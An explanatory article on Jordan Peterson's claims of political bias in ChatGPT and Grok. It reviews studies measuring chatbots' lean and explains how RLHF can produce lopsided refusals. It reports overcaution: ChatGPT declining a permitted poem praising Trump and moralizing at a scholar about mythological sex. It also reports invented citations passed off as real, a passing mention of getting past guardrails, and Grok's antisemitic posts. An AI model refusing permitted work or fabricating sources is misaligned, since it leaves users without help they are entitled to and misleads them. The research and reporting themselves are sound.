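# Jordan Peterson's claims of political bias in ChatGPT

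## What did Peterson say about ChatGPT, and what examples did he give?

Jordan Peterson is a Canadian psychologist, podcaster and commentator. In 2023 he began saying that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had a "woke" slant, using the word as a pejorative for progressive views on race, sex, gender and inequality. At first he blamed rules that OpenAI had added to the system. Later he also blamed the text it was trained on. Conservatives in the United States were making much the same complaint, some of them months before he did.

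Peterson's complaints about political bias began before ChatGPT. He resigned his tenured post at the University of Toronto in January 2022, and according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Jordan Peterson*, he cited the university's diversity, equity and inclusion mandates as a chief concern. Moench (2026) recalls that at his peak he was "something like the Galileo of anti-wokeness". He returned to his quarrel with universities when he later explained what he thought had gone wrong with chatbots.

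OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within two months it had more than 100 million monthly users, according to *The politics of AI*, a 2023 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. ChatGPT uses a large language model, a program that writes an answer by predicting one small piece of text after another. The free version ran on GPT-3.5, and from March 2023 paying customers could choose the newer GPT-4.

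Companies build chatbots like ChatGPT in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. For GPT-3, a predecessor of the ChatGPT models, OpenAI weighted that collection at roughly 60% crawled web pages, 22% curated web content, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. The company then fine-tunes the model with further training, which changes its internal numbers so that it answers in the way the company wants. OpenAI used a form of fine-tuning called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people grade the model's answers and the training makes it more likely to give the kind they preferred. A company can also add a content filter, a separate program that checks the chatbot's inputs or outputs and can block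 them. "Guardrails" is a loose term for everything a company adds to limit the answers, whether by fine-tuning, written instructions or content filters. A "refusal" is an answer in which the chatbot declines the request.

Peterson usually treated the guardrails as a separate layer on top of a sound model. That description fits a content filter, but it fits fine-tuning poorly because fine-tuning changes the model itself and leaves no separate layer to remove.

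### The poems about Trump and Biden

The complaint already had a standard example when Peterson took it up. On 31 January 2023, Henry Brechter, managing editor of the media-bias website AllSides, asked ChatGPT for a poem admiring President Joe Biden and another admiring former president Donald Trump. He or a colleague had seen someone try this on Twitter. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports that ChatGPT wrote the Biden poem but answered the Trump request with a statement that it strives "to remain neutral and impartial".

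The next day, a post showing the same contrast went viral. ChatGPT had refused to write a poem about Trump's "positive attributes" but had written one about Biden's. The post drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* (2023). Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since cut ties with the company and was running Twitter, replied, "It is a serious concern." Guynn (2023), in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, quotes the Trump refusal as ruling out content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature", while the Biden poem called him "a leader with a heart so true".

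This example probably spread because only the name differs between the two requests, and the reason ChatGPT gave for declining one poem applies equally to the other. Critics also objected to answers on other topics. Guynn mentions answers about drag queen story hours. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* reports that ChatGPT refused the same Trump request, and also that it defined "woman" in terms of gender identity and gave answers somewhat hostile to fossil fuels. The answers on these other topics are harder to judge, because a reader must first decide what a neutral answer would have been.

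OpenAI mostly could not explain the refusals. People who worked there told Semafor that researchers had noticed a whole category of requests that the model wrongly refused, and that they could not work out why some of these refusals happened. Semafor's reporter learned that OpenAI had never created any training or rule to make the model avoid Trump. The reporter guessed that the people who graded answers during training would have marked down incendiary ones, political or not. Because online writing about Trump is full of vitriol, the model may have learned to avoid his name as well as the vitriol. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day as the viral post that the company was trying to make the default settings "more neutral", and that this was "harder than it sounds".

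The denial came from unnamed insiders with an obvious interest in making it, and the mechanism was an untested guess. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator, was also guessing when he told Semafor that the disclaimers looked "hard coded" to him. The two sides disagreed only about intent. OpenAI's own people agreed that the refusals were mistakes, and a double standard can exist without being intended.

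The refusal eventually ended, but it is unclear when. *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi* (Thapa, 2023) reported as early as 3 February that the problem had been fixed. Brookings still got the refusal in mid-April and did not get a Trump poem until early May. Chance may explain some of this conflict, since ChatGPT can answer the same request differently on different occasions, as Brookings found with other questions. A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence, but this refusal was not a fluke, because AllSides, Fox and Brookings each reproduced it separately, with about ten weeks between the AllSides and Brookings tests.

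Brookings also found a subtler asymmetry when it asked ChatGPT, in separate questions, whether Biden was a good president and whether Trump had been one. ChatGPT claimed to be neutral both times, but then listed several of Biden's "notable accomplishments" and none of Trump's.

Immanuel Can (2024), a pseudonymous member of a philosophy forum, says in *Trusting ChatGPT* that Peterson ran the poem test himself. In this account, Peterson asked for a poem in praise of Trump and ChatGPT refused, but it wrote one about Biden when given the same command. Other members of the forum tried the request in April 2024 and received Trump poems at once. One of them thought that Peterson had asked only for a poem, with no mention of praise. Immanuel Can's account is second-hand, so it is not enough evidence to count the poems among Peterson's own examples.

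### The conversation with Roemmele, May 2023

*Jordan Peterson's Dire Warning About A.I* reports that Peterson, taking questions at a talk in London, Ontario, in early 2023, warned that chatbots could destabilise society and that people would need wisdom equal to their technical power. His complaint about political bias came later, on 15 May 2023, in The Daily Wire's *ChatGPT and the Dawn of Computerized Hyper-Intelligence* (2023), a podcast episode with the entrepreneur and technology writer Brian Roemmele.

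The wording below comes from a machine transcript on Petersonsphere, which has no speaker labels and spells Roemmele's name "Romley". The speaker is usually clear from the content, since one man mentions his own lectures and the other calls him "Dr. Peterson". The order of topics also matches the chapter list on VoiceRank, which has headings such as "Jordan Peterson argues with AI" and "When ChatGPT lies". The substance is therefore reliable enough, though any given word might be wrong.

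Peterson told a story about an ancient Egyptian papyrus. He had asked ChatGPT about an obscure version of the myth of Horus and Osiris, particularly the sexual element in a battle between two gods, and wanted citations and quotations from experts. ChatGPT supplied them quickly, but he said it then "moralized at me" about the sex and told him the subject might conflict with community guidelines. He "gave it hell" and demanded purely academic answers. It apologised and preached less, but he had to remind it occasionally.

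This is the only exchange in the public part of the episode in which Peterson describes ChatGPT preaching at him. It is decent evidence that the guardrails were clumsy and got in a scholar's way, but almost no evidence of progressive bias. People of any party can be squeamish about sex, and a company that wanted to keep pornography out of a mass-market product would end up about as cautious whatever its politics.

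His conclusions were far more political than his example. He said ChatGPT reacted like "a super intelligent child that's trying to please", perhaps one raised by the "woke" counterpart of evangelical preachers. Later in the conversation he described "this idiot superego that people have overlaid on it for ideological reasons". The superego is Sigmund Freud's name for the part of the mind that holds moral prohibitions. Peterson thought ChatGPT's superego was "shallow and algorithmic", and no match for the many connections the underlying model had learned.

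Roemmele brought up ChatGPT's stock reply that it is only an AI model and has no opinion on a subject, and Peterson asked who was putting that there. Roemmele described a filter, not much more complicated than a spelling checker, that checked words and concepts at the door of a black box. He was sure that the stock reply could not come from the model itself, but he named no source for any of this. Semafor's reporting three months earlier had instead pointed to what the model learned in training. In this conversation, then, the phrase "for ideological reasons" rested on a suspicion that both men already shared. Peterson also called it a "stroke of genius" that Roemmele had found ways past the guardrails.

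Separately from his claims of political bias, Peterson complained that ChatGPT invented references. He always looked them up and estimated that 85 or 90 percent were genuine, but sometimes ChatGPT made up an article and presented it as real. When he pointed this out, it apologised and gave him a correct reference. Roemmele had also seen it give web addresses that led nowhere and attribute papers to real scientists who had never written them.

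AI researchers call these inventions hallucinations. They occur because a language model predicts plausible text, which can include plausible citations to sources that don't exist. They are not inherently political. Semafor's example was a series of fictitious record-holders for crossing the English Channel on foot. Peterson found the false references puzzling and rather interesting, and wondered whether they differed much from creative thinking. He did not treat them as a plot. An invented source could favour one side of a political dispute, but he gave no example of that.

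In the episode, Peterson also called ChatGPT "the ultimate postmodernist" to make a point about understanding, though he normally uses the term as an accusation. He describes postmodernists as holding that meaning lies only in the relations between words, and those relations were all ChatGPT had to work with. A person who hears a story about a band saw accident, by contrast, can picture it and then keep his hand away from the blade.

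Despite his "superego" remark, Peterson liked ChatGPT a lot. He had used it heavily for the previous month while working on a book about the Bible, alongside Google, a website of Bible translations and the University of Toronto library. Together, he said, these gave him something like a team of PhD-level researchers in every field. He had asked ChatGPT how the physicist Roger Penrose's ideas on quantum measurement relate to Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, and it "did a fine job". It had also produced what he considered an intelligent discussion of Noah's ark, Adam's stewardship of the garden and the mass extinctions that humans have caused. He rated it as good at research as a top graduate student, and much faster.

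Peterson and Roemmele discussed two remedies. The first was private, local AI that would run on a person's own device, have access to everything its owner had read and seen, and disconnect from the internet when necessary. Roemmele had a prototype but no funding. Peterson had little faith in legislators, who he thought would be "legislating for 2016 in 2030". His argument for local AI was mostly about privacy and protection from companies and governments that track what people buy and do. Local AI would help with political bias only if owners could also choose or retrain the model.

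The other remedy was to change the text. A former student of Peterson's had built an app that answered questions from the King James Bible, and they planned to add Milton, Dante and Augustine. A second system, not yet launched, contained everything Peterson had written plus his transcribed lectures. (The lectures are "a couple of million words" at one point in the transcript and about 20 million soon afterwards.) He remarked in passing that ChatGPT had learned from "garbage", from noise as well as signal, but he did not yet say that the garbage was political. A chatbot built from the Bible or from Peterson's lectures also has a slant, by design, though it has the advantage that users know what the slant is.

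### Grok and the turn to the training text

On 8 December 2023 Musk's new company xAI released a chatbot called Grok to paying subscribers of X (formerly Twitter). Musk had promised an alternative to what he saw as ChatGPT's liberal bias. On 20 December Peterson wrote on X that he had been using Grok and ChatGPT "a lot as research assistants", and that Grok was "near as woke" as ChatGPT. The quotations come from a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald, and the date of the post is based on the Spokesman-Review's publication of the same report on 23 December.

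Musk replied, "Unfortunately, the Internet (on which it is trained), is overrun with woke nonsense." He said the current version was only a beta and promised that "Grok will get better."

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*, Peterson held that woke thinking had saturated modern academic writing, and that this had corrupted today's language models beyond repair. He also said that he trusted Musk, unlike OpenAI, not to add a layer of virtue-signalling to his product. The Decoder's quotations differ from the Post's even where both report the same sentence ("almost as woke" for "near as woke"), so they are best treated as paraphrases.

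The post changes the argument. In May Peterson had described a capable model with an ideological superego on top. In December he was using a chatbot that he believed had no such superego, and it gave him nearly the same answers. If he was right about both chatbots, the main cause of what he disliked must be the training text rather than the added rules. He did not draw that conclusion, and kept the added rules as an explanation for OpenAI and the training text as an explanation for everybody.

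It is unclear whether Grok lacked an overlay. The Post reported that xAI had programmed it to give vulgar and sarcastic answers on request, so someone had shaped its behaviour after pretraining. Peterson was trusting that nobody had shaped it politically.

The quoted parts of his post contain no example of a woke answer from Grok. Other users did post examples, and the Post's reporters got the same responses when they checked. Grok answered "yes" when a user asked whether trans women are real women, and it endorsed diversity programmes. It also told an anti-vaccine influencer that vaccines do not cause autism. That last answer is correct, so a complaint that a chatbot is "woke" could be about a contestable moral view or about a fact that the user did not want to hear.

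Musk had trouble keeping his promise. Musk Watch reported that a year and a half later he was still publicly criticizing Grok's "embarrassing" responses. Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI told the chatbot over the July 4 weekend of 2025 not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that it then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

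### The conversation with Andreessen, January 2025

Peterson made his fullest statement in an episode with Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and a large venture capital firm. They recorded it on 18 December 2024, and it appeared on 16 January 2025. The transcript in Metacast's *Ethics, Power, and Progress* (2025) also lacks speaker labels, but the two men are again easy to tell apart.

Peterson first said that language models learn too much from the "over-proliferation of nonsense that characterizes the present", because time has not yet sorted the good recent writing from the bad. Universities used to solve the same problem for young people by teaching the classics, with the Bible at the core and Dante, Shakespeare, Goethe and Dostoevsky around it. A designer could do something similar with a model, for instance by counting each word of Shakespeare 10,000 times as heavily as a word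 from the last five years of the New York Times.

This idea is more workable than his claim the year before that the models were corrupt beyond repair. A developer can give some texts more weight than others, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. It is an open question whether giving Shakespeare much more weight would change a chatbot's answers about immigration or abortion, and Peterson offered no experiment to test it.

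Andreessen granted that recent text played some part, but said most of what disturbed people came from companies deliberately training their models to be that way. Peterson immediately agreed. He now described a double effect, in which some of the damage came from the text and the rest from "conscious manipulation of the learning process in an ideological direction", which he called "absolutely ethically unforgivable". A moment later he added that "even Grok is pretty damn woke", and said he knew nobody had interfered with it at that level, but did not explain how he knew.

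Peterson had been describing an ideological overlay for 19 months when he asked Andreessen how it was done. Andreessen explained RLHF and said that many of the people who set the rules for it had come from the trust and safety teams of social media companies, which decide what users may post. Peterson replied that he hadn't known that.

Andreessen's account deserves more attention than Roemmele's because he knows the industry from the inside. But he is also an investor who wants small AI companies to be free to compete with the large laboratories. He named no documents or tests to support the claim that the slant was deliberate, and Peterson did not ask for any. Speaking from his own experience, Peterson said that he had used both Grok and ChatGPT extensively, that they were very useful, and that "they lie all the time". He also said that he had helped develop AI systems that did not seem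 to have the training-text problem, but he gave no results.

Illness has since limited his public life. He was hospitalized with pneumonia and sepsis in the summer of 2025, and Moench reports that his daughter announced further neurological complications in April 2026.

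## Does ChatGPT lean left when it is tested?

Academics began testing ChatGPT for political bias within weeks of its release, months before Peterson first complained about it. Nearly every test has found that ChatGPT leans left, but how far depends heavily on how the researcher asks the questions.

ChatGPT's answers vary from one try to the next, so screenshots like those of the Trump and Biden poems can't settle whether it leans left. In *More human than human* (2023), Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues gave ChatGPT the same 62 political statements 100 times, and its answers to some of them ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

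People also choose which screenshots to post. Suppose a chatbot randomly refuses one request in ten. A user who asks for poems about two rival politicians will get only the first poem 9% of the time, and only the second another 9%. If thousands of people try this, hundreds will get apparent proof of bias against one politician and hundreds more against the other, and which kind goes viral will depend on who posts their results.

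In a fair test, therefore, the researcher fixes the list of questions before seeing any answers. The researcher asks each question many times and in several wordings, including some that state the opposite, because a chatbot may tend to agree with whatever it is shown. The questions should also resemble what people really ask chatbots. The researcher also has to say what a neutral answer would be, and there is no agreement about that.

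### The questionnaires of 2023

In *The political ideology of conversational AI*, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) tested ChatGPT with voting-advice applications, websites where voters respond to policy statements and learn which party agrees with them most. The researchers registered their plan in advance, gave ChatGPT the 38 statements from Germany's Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 election, and told it to answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". Its answers matched the Greens by 72.4%, the Socialists by 67.1%, the Conservatives by 55.3% and the Nationalists by 38.2%. For example, ChatGPT agreed with raising taxes on air traffic and disagreed with ending family reunification for recognised refugees. On 30 statements from a Dutch site, its answers were again closest to those of the Greens.

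They then put the German statements to ChatGPT five more times: once unchanged, and then in reverse order, in a different register, negated and translated. The Greens came first or tied for first every time. (The paper's headline figure of 630 statements counts these repeats. There were 130 different ones.)

One of their comparisons makes ChatGPT's lean look bigger than it was. To compare ChatGPT with the German electorate, they turned its agreement scores into something like vote shares, dividing each party's score by the total for all six parties. On this measure, ChatGPT favoured the Socialists by 13.7 percentage points more than the voters did. But a chatbot that agreed equally with all six parties would give each a sixth of its "vote", which is already about 11 points more than the Socialists' real share, so the agreement scores themselves are better evidence.

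Rozado (2023) gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them placed it on the left. The exception, the Nolan Test, placed it in the centre. Rozado often added "please choose one of the following" to push ChatGPT into taking a side, and mostly gave each test only once, by hand.

Fourteen results out of fifteen are weaker evidence than they sound, because the tests are not independent of one another and some are of doubtful quality. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that one came from a website that also offers to tell visitors which of seven Greek gods they resemble. Rozado concedes in a follow-up, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), that any single test is open to criticism. For that reason the study used 11 tests, which it gave to 24 chatbot models.

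Motoki and colleagues tried to get around the quality of the quiz. In spring 2023, using GPT-3.5 according to the University of East Anglia, they collected ChatGPT's ordinary answers to the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire. They also had it answer as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They coded each answer from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), averaged over the 100 runs, and fitted a line across the 62 statements:

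ordinary answer = β₀ + β₁ × answer in the role + error

Once the answers are standardised, β₁ is the correlation between the two sets. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposites. ChatGPT's ordinary answers correlated at 0.96 with its answers as a Democrat and at −0.12 with its answers as a Republican, though the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On 62 questions with no political content, its answers in both roles agreed strongly with its ordinary answers, as expected. The pattern also held in Brazil and Britain, where the correlations were 0.97 for a Lula supporter and 0.98 for a Labour supporter.

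A weakness of this method is that it compares ChatGPT's usual answers with its own impression of a Republican, which may be inaccurate. When Motoki and colleagues had it answer as a member of the military, a group that leans Republican, its answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat. They read this as further evidence of bias. It could also mean that GPT-3.5 was bad at imitating anyone whose answers would differ from its usual ones, which would make the Republican comparison much less informative.

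*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) gives some support to the second reading. GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing libertarian roles from authoritarian ones, while GPT-4 was better at adopting roles that conflicted with its own lean. Both models still scored in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass.

### Does forcing an answer distort the result?

All three research teams of 2023 used the Political Compass, a test of 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. ChatGPT's users rarely ask for its opinion in this forced-choice form.

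Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass to language models, 10 of which had used instructions meant to make the model choose an answer. When the researchers left those instructions out, three of the four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they tested never picked an answer, and the fourth picked one only once. They then read 100 of these non-answers from their ten models. In 95 the model said it could not express an opinion, in 63 it gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were refusals.

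They also pressured the models to choose an answer, even telling them that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly chose one, but GPT-4 hardly ever did.

They object that if a model takes sides only under pressure, the side it takes reveals little about how it treats its users. Small changes in wording can also change its answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten near-identical wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's 2020 placements on the Political Compass website.

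This can mislead. Suppose a chatbot has no lean on the minimum wage but tends to agree with whatever it is shown.

| Invented wording | Invented answer | What a researcher would record |
|---|---|---|
| "The government should raise the minimum wage. Agree or disagree?" | "Agree." | A left-wing answer |
| "The government should leave the minimum wage alone. Agree or disagree?" | "Agree." | A right-wing answer |
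| "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" | A paragraph on higher pay and possible job losses, with no verdict | No side taken |

A researcher who used only the first wording would report a lean that doesn't exist. Something similar affected one of the 2023 results. When Hartmann and colleagues negated the Political Compass statements, GPT-3.5 scored much closer to the centre, although still on the left.

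The objection applies much more strongly to the size of the lean than to its direction. In the tests by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5's position moved a lot but stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. Random noise would sometimes have moved it out of that quarter.

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the lean in a way that would withstand these criticisms. They took the 62 Political Compass statements and added 27 from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey with properly documented questions. They used each statement in its original form, reworded, and rewritten to express the opposite political view. They combined each version with ten lead-ins, nine of which let the model answer in its own words, making 30 variations per statement. Testing 11 models, seven of them fine-tuned as assistants, three times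 each produced 88,110 answers. A separate model then sorted the answers into agree, disagree, neutral or unrelated, and the researchers dropped the third that it could not classify confidently.

For each side of politics, they took the share of answers agreeing with that side's statements and subtracted the share disagreeing. The overall score is then

(right score − left score) / 2

and it runs from −1 (fully left) to 1 (fully right). A model that agrees with a statement and also with its opposite scores close to zero, so the chatbot in the invented example would no longer look left-wing.

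No model scored clearly on the right, and most of the fine-tuned ones scored on the left. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left, while GPT-4 was fairly close to the centre. The most slanted models were only about halfway to the left-wing extreme. GPT-3.5 scored further left on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey, which may be partly due to how the statements were phrased. It agreed both with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect support and with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone.

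The result for GPT-4 seems to conflict with the 2024 study that placed it on the libertarian left. The most likely explanation is that the tests used different formats. The Political Compass requires the model to agree or disagree with every statement, whereas Faulborn and colleagues could record a two-sided answer as neutral. Their format is closer to a user asking GPT-4 an ordinary question.

### When people judge the answers

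Westwood and colleagues (2025) had people judge chatbots' answers instead of giving the chatbots a questionnaire. Participants said whether each answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises the finding that people saw a leftward slant in various models and preferred the more neutral answers. This is harder for ChatGPT's defenders to dismiss than a quiz score, because readers noticed the slant themselves.

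Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that that design has a gap, because a refusal has no slant but doesn't satisfy anyone either. They asked people whether they approved of answers to 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily loaded, covering 20 disputes about American policy, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The 7,434 Americans who took part gave their own position on an issue before rating an answer, without knowing which model had written it. In the results below, 0 means strong disapproval, 0.5 is the midpoint and 1 is strong approval.

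| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to take the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to take the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
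| GPT-5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

OpenAI's model had the widest gap of the five, at 0.12. This is probably the best single measurement of its lean, since the questions were realistic and people from both sides judged the answers. The lean is real but moderate. Conservatives approved of GPT's ordinary answers on balance, and the gap was less than half the 0.28 measured for answers that deliberately took the liberal side.

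The lean also varied by subject. Most of the models did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech.

Grok came out almost even, partly because its slants on different issues cancelled out. Liberals liked its answers better on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives liked them better on deportation and transgender athletes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar mix in political conversations, where Grok was conservative on security and liberal on social justice. The five other models almost always framed racial equality, economic inequality and environmental policy in liberal terms. That study used language models as judges, and they may share the lean they were meant to detect, so the human ratings deserve more weight.

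Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, five mainstream and two openly political, and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

When Stray and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to give each side a paragraph, it could write an answer that both sides liked about equally. Some people still object to two-sided answers. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the two-sided answer than for one that took their own side.

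### Do chatbots favour existing policy?

A University of Waterloo study published in October 2026 found that chatbots tend to favor existing policies, which seems at first to point the other way. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović gave six chatbots a series of policy dilemmas, each in two versions. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one about pausing wind turbines while birds migrate, which would give up 1% of the turbines' emissions savings. The chatbot advised against the pause when it was a new proposal, but the same chatbot advised keeping it when it was already policy and the question was whether to repeal it. Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots advised going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new.

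PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models showed a similar tendency. They endorsed inaction more often than people did and tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

Favouring the status quo is different from leaning right, although it sounds conservative. The Waterloo researchers held the dilemma constant and changed only which option was already in place. A chatbot could lean left on every one of their topics and still give these results. In practice, the habit would favour existing policies from either side, an established diversity programme as much as an established tax cut.

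A tendency to favor existing policy is another reason to distrust questionnaires that use only one wording. A chatbot with this tendency is likely to reject a proposal to end family reunification for refugees, and the researcher will record a left-wing answer. It is also likely to reject a new tax on flights, which looks right-wing. ChatGPT supported higher flight taxes in the German test, so this tendency can't explain all of its left-wing answers.

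### What would a neutral answer be?

These studies disagree partly because they compare ChatGPT with different baselines. For the Political Compass and for Faulborn and colleagues, neutral is the midpoint of a scale. The midpoint is easy to calculate, but it depends on which statements the test includes.

Researchers have also compared ChatGPT with the public. Hartmann and colleagues did this using election results. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2025) compared ChatGPT with the average American and found a mismatch in values, and political leanings whose direction depended on the theme. In *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025), ChatGPT placed itself on a left-right scale and answered 16 questions on political economy. Judged by where people with similar answers stood, it was further left than it had placed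 itself.

A standard of neutrality based on public opinion changes with the country and the year, so a chatbot that matched German voters would count as biased in Texas. Stray and colleagues also complain that nobody has given an argument for treating either the average opinion or the zero point of a test as neutral.

Their own standard is based on how much each side approves of an answer. They first rule out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they pick the one that both sides approve of most equally. The answer that gave each side a paragraph met this standard on 60% of the issues, more than any other kind. So giving each side equal space is a fairly good way to get equal approval, at least on questions of value.

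Balanced arguments are a poor approach to questions of fact. Rozado thinks a chatbot can legitimately say that vaccines do not cause autism, because the evidence supports this, but he wants balanced arguments on abortion or the death penalty, which evidence alone cannot decide. Stray and colleagues made the same distinction when they chose their issues, including carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing. The older questionnaires were written with less care. The Political Compass, for example, includes a question on whether astrology "accurately explains many things", which has a correct answer and no obvious politics.

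## Does the lean come from added rules or from the training text?

Researchers can test both of Peterson's explanations on base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Base models should already show the lean if it comes from the training text, but not if it comes from added rules. Both explanations could be partly true, so the size of the lean before and after fine-tuning matters as well as its direction.

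Base models often ramble or ignore the question, which weakens the test because incoherent answers pull any measured lean towards zero. A base model that looks neutral may therefore have a lean that the test didn't detect.

### How a model learns to refuse

Roemmele thought ChatGPT's stock refusals came from an outside filter. But a model can also learn to refuse during fine-tuning, and switching off the filters would not remove those refusals. Open chatbots still refuse some requests when people run them on their own computers without any company's filter.

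OpenAI had described its method eight months before it released ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explained how they turned GPT-3 into a more obedient model called InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 requests.
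2. For about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score.
3. The language model then practised on about 31,000 requests. The reward model scored its answers, and the training changed the language model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model that came out of step 1.

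None of these steps requires a political rule, but the contractors' preferences matter a great deal. OpenAI chose them partly by testing how sensitive they were to what different demographic groups prefer and how well they spotted harmful text. A critic could fairly wonder whether that test favoured progressive applicants. Even after this screening, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

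The mathematics shows how much a mild preference among raters can matter. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. A result set out by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, then gives the odds that a fully trained model will answer A rather than B:

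tuned odds = original odds × exp((rA − rB) / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. The smaller it is, the further the model can move.

Suppose a user asks for a poem praising a politician, and before this training the model is equally likely to write it or politely refuse. Raters prefer the refusal 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, so the two answers' scores differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the tuned model's odds of refusing are exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. It now refuses 98% of the time, although raters preferred the poem 40% of the time.

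| Raters who prefer the refusal | Refusals after training, β = 1 | Refusals after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |

If 60% of raters preferred a refusal for Trump and only 40% preferred one for Biden, then by the same arithmetic the chatbot would almost always refuse the Trump poem and almost always write the Biden one. This fits the guess by Semafor's reporter that raters had marked down incendiary answers, but proving it would require the ratings themselves.

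In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case, in which the minority's preference virtually disappears, "preference collapse". The formula describes training that reaches its target, and a developer can soften the effect by stopping early. But Xiao and colleagues point out that the target is also skewed, because the original odds stay in the formula. If a model starts out three times as likely to give a left-wing answer as a right-wing one, and the raters are evenly split, it will still be three times as likely to do so after training. The effects of Peterson's two causes therefore multiply.

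### Base models and fine-tuned models compared

Early evidence pointed mainly to fine-tuning. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means that a model's spread of answers matched a group's exactly, and 0 means that the two were as far apart as possible. These are the scores for two OpenAI models:

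| Political group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model matched conservatives and liberals equally well. The tuned model matched everyone worse, and its match with conservatives fell the most. Its answers also became much more uniform, typically with more than 99% of the probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden. This is consistent with preference collapse, and liberals themselves are rarely so unanimous.

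OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups that resembled InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI may have used different raters for its commercial models. OpenAI also published little about how these models differed, so feedback may not explain the whole change. AI21 Labs tuned a model with human feedback too, and it stayed close to the company's base models, so the method doesn't always produce a large shift.

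Later work found some lean in base models too. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared 20 chatbot models, six base models and two models that had been deliberately fine-tuned towards one side, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. He used four measures:

- whether a model's writing used more of the two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress ("gun violence") or of Republicans ("balanced budget");
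- whether its policy recommendations on 27 topics were left-wing, centrist or right-wing, as judged by another language model;
- how warmly it wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists;
- where three political orientation tests placed it.

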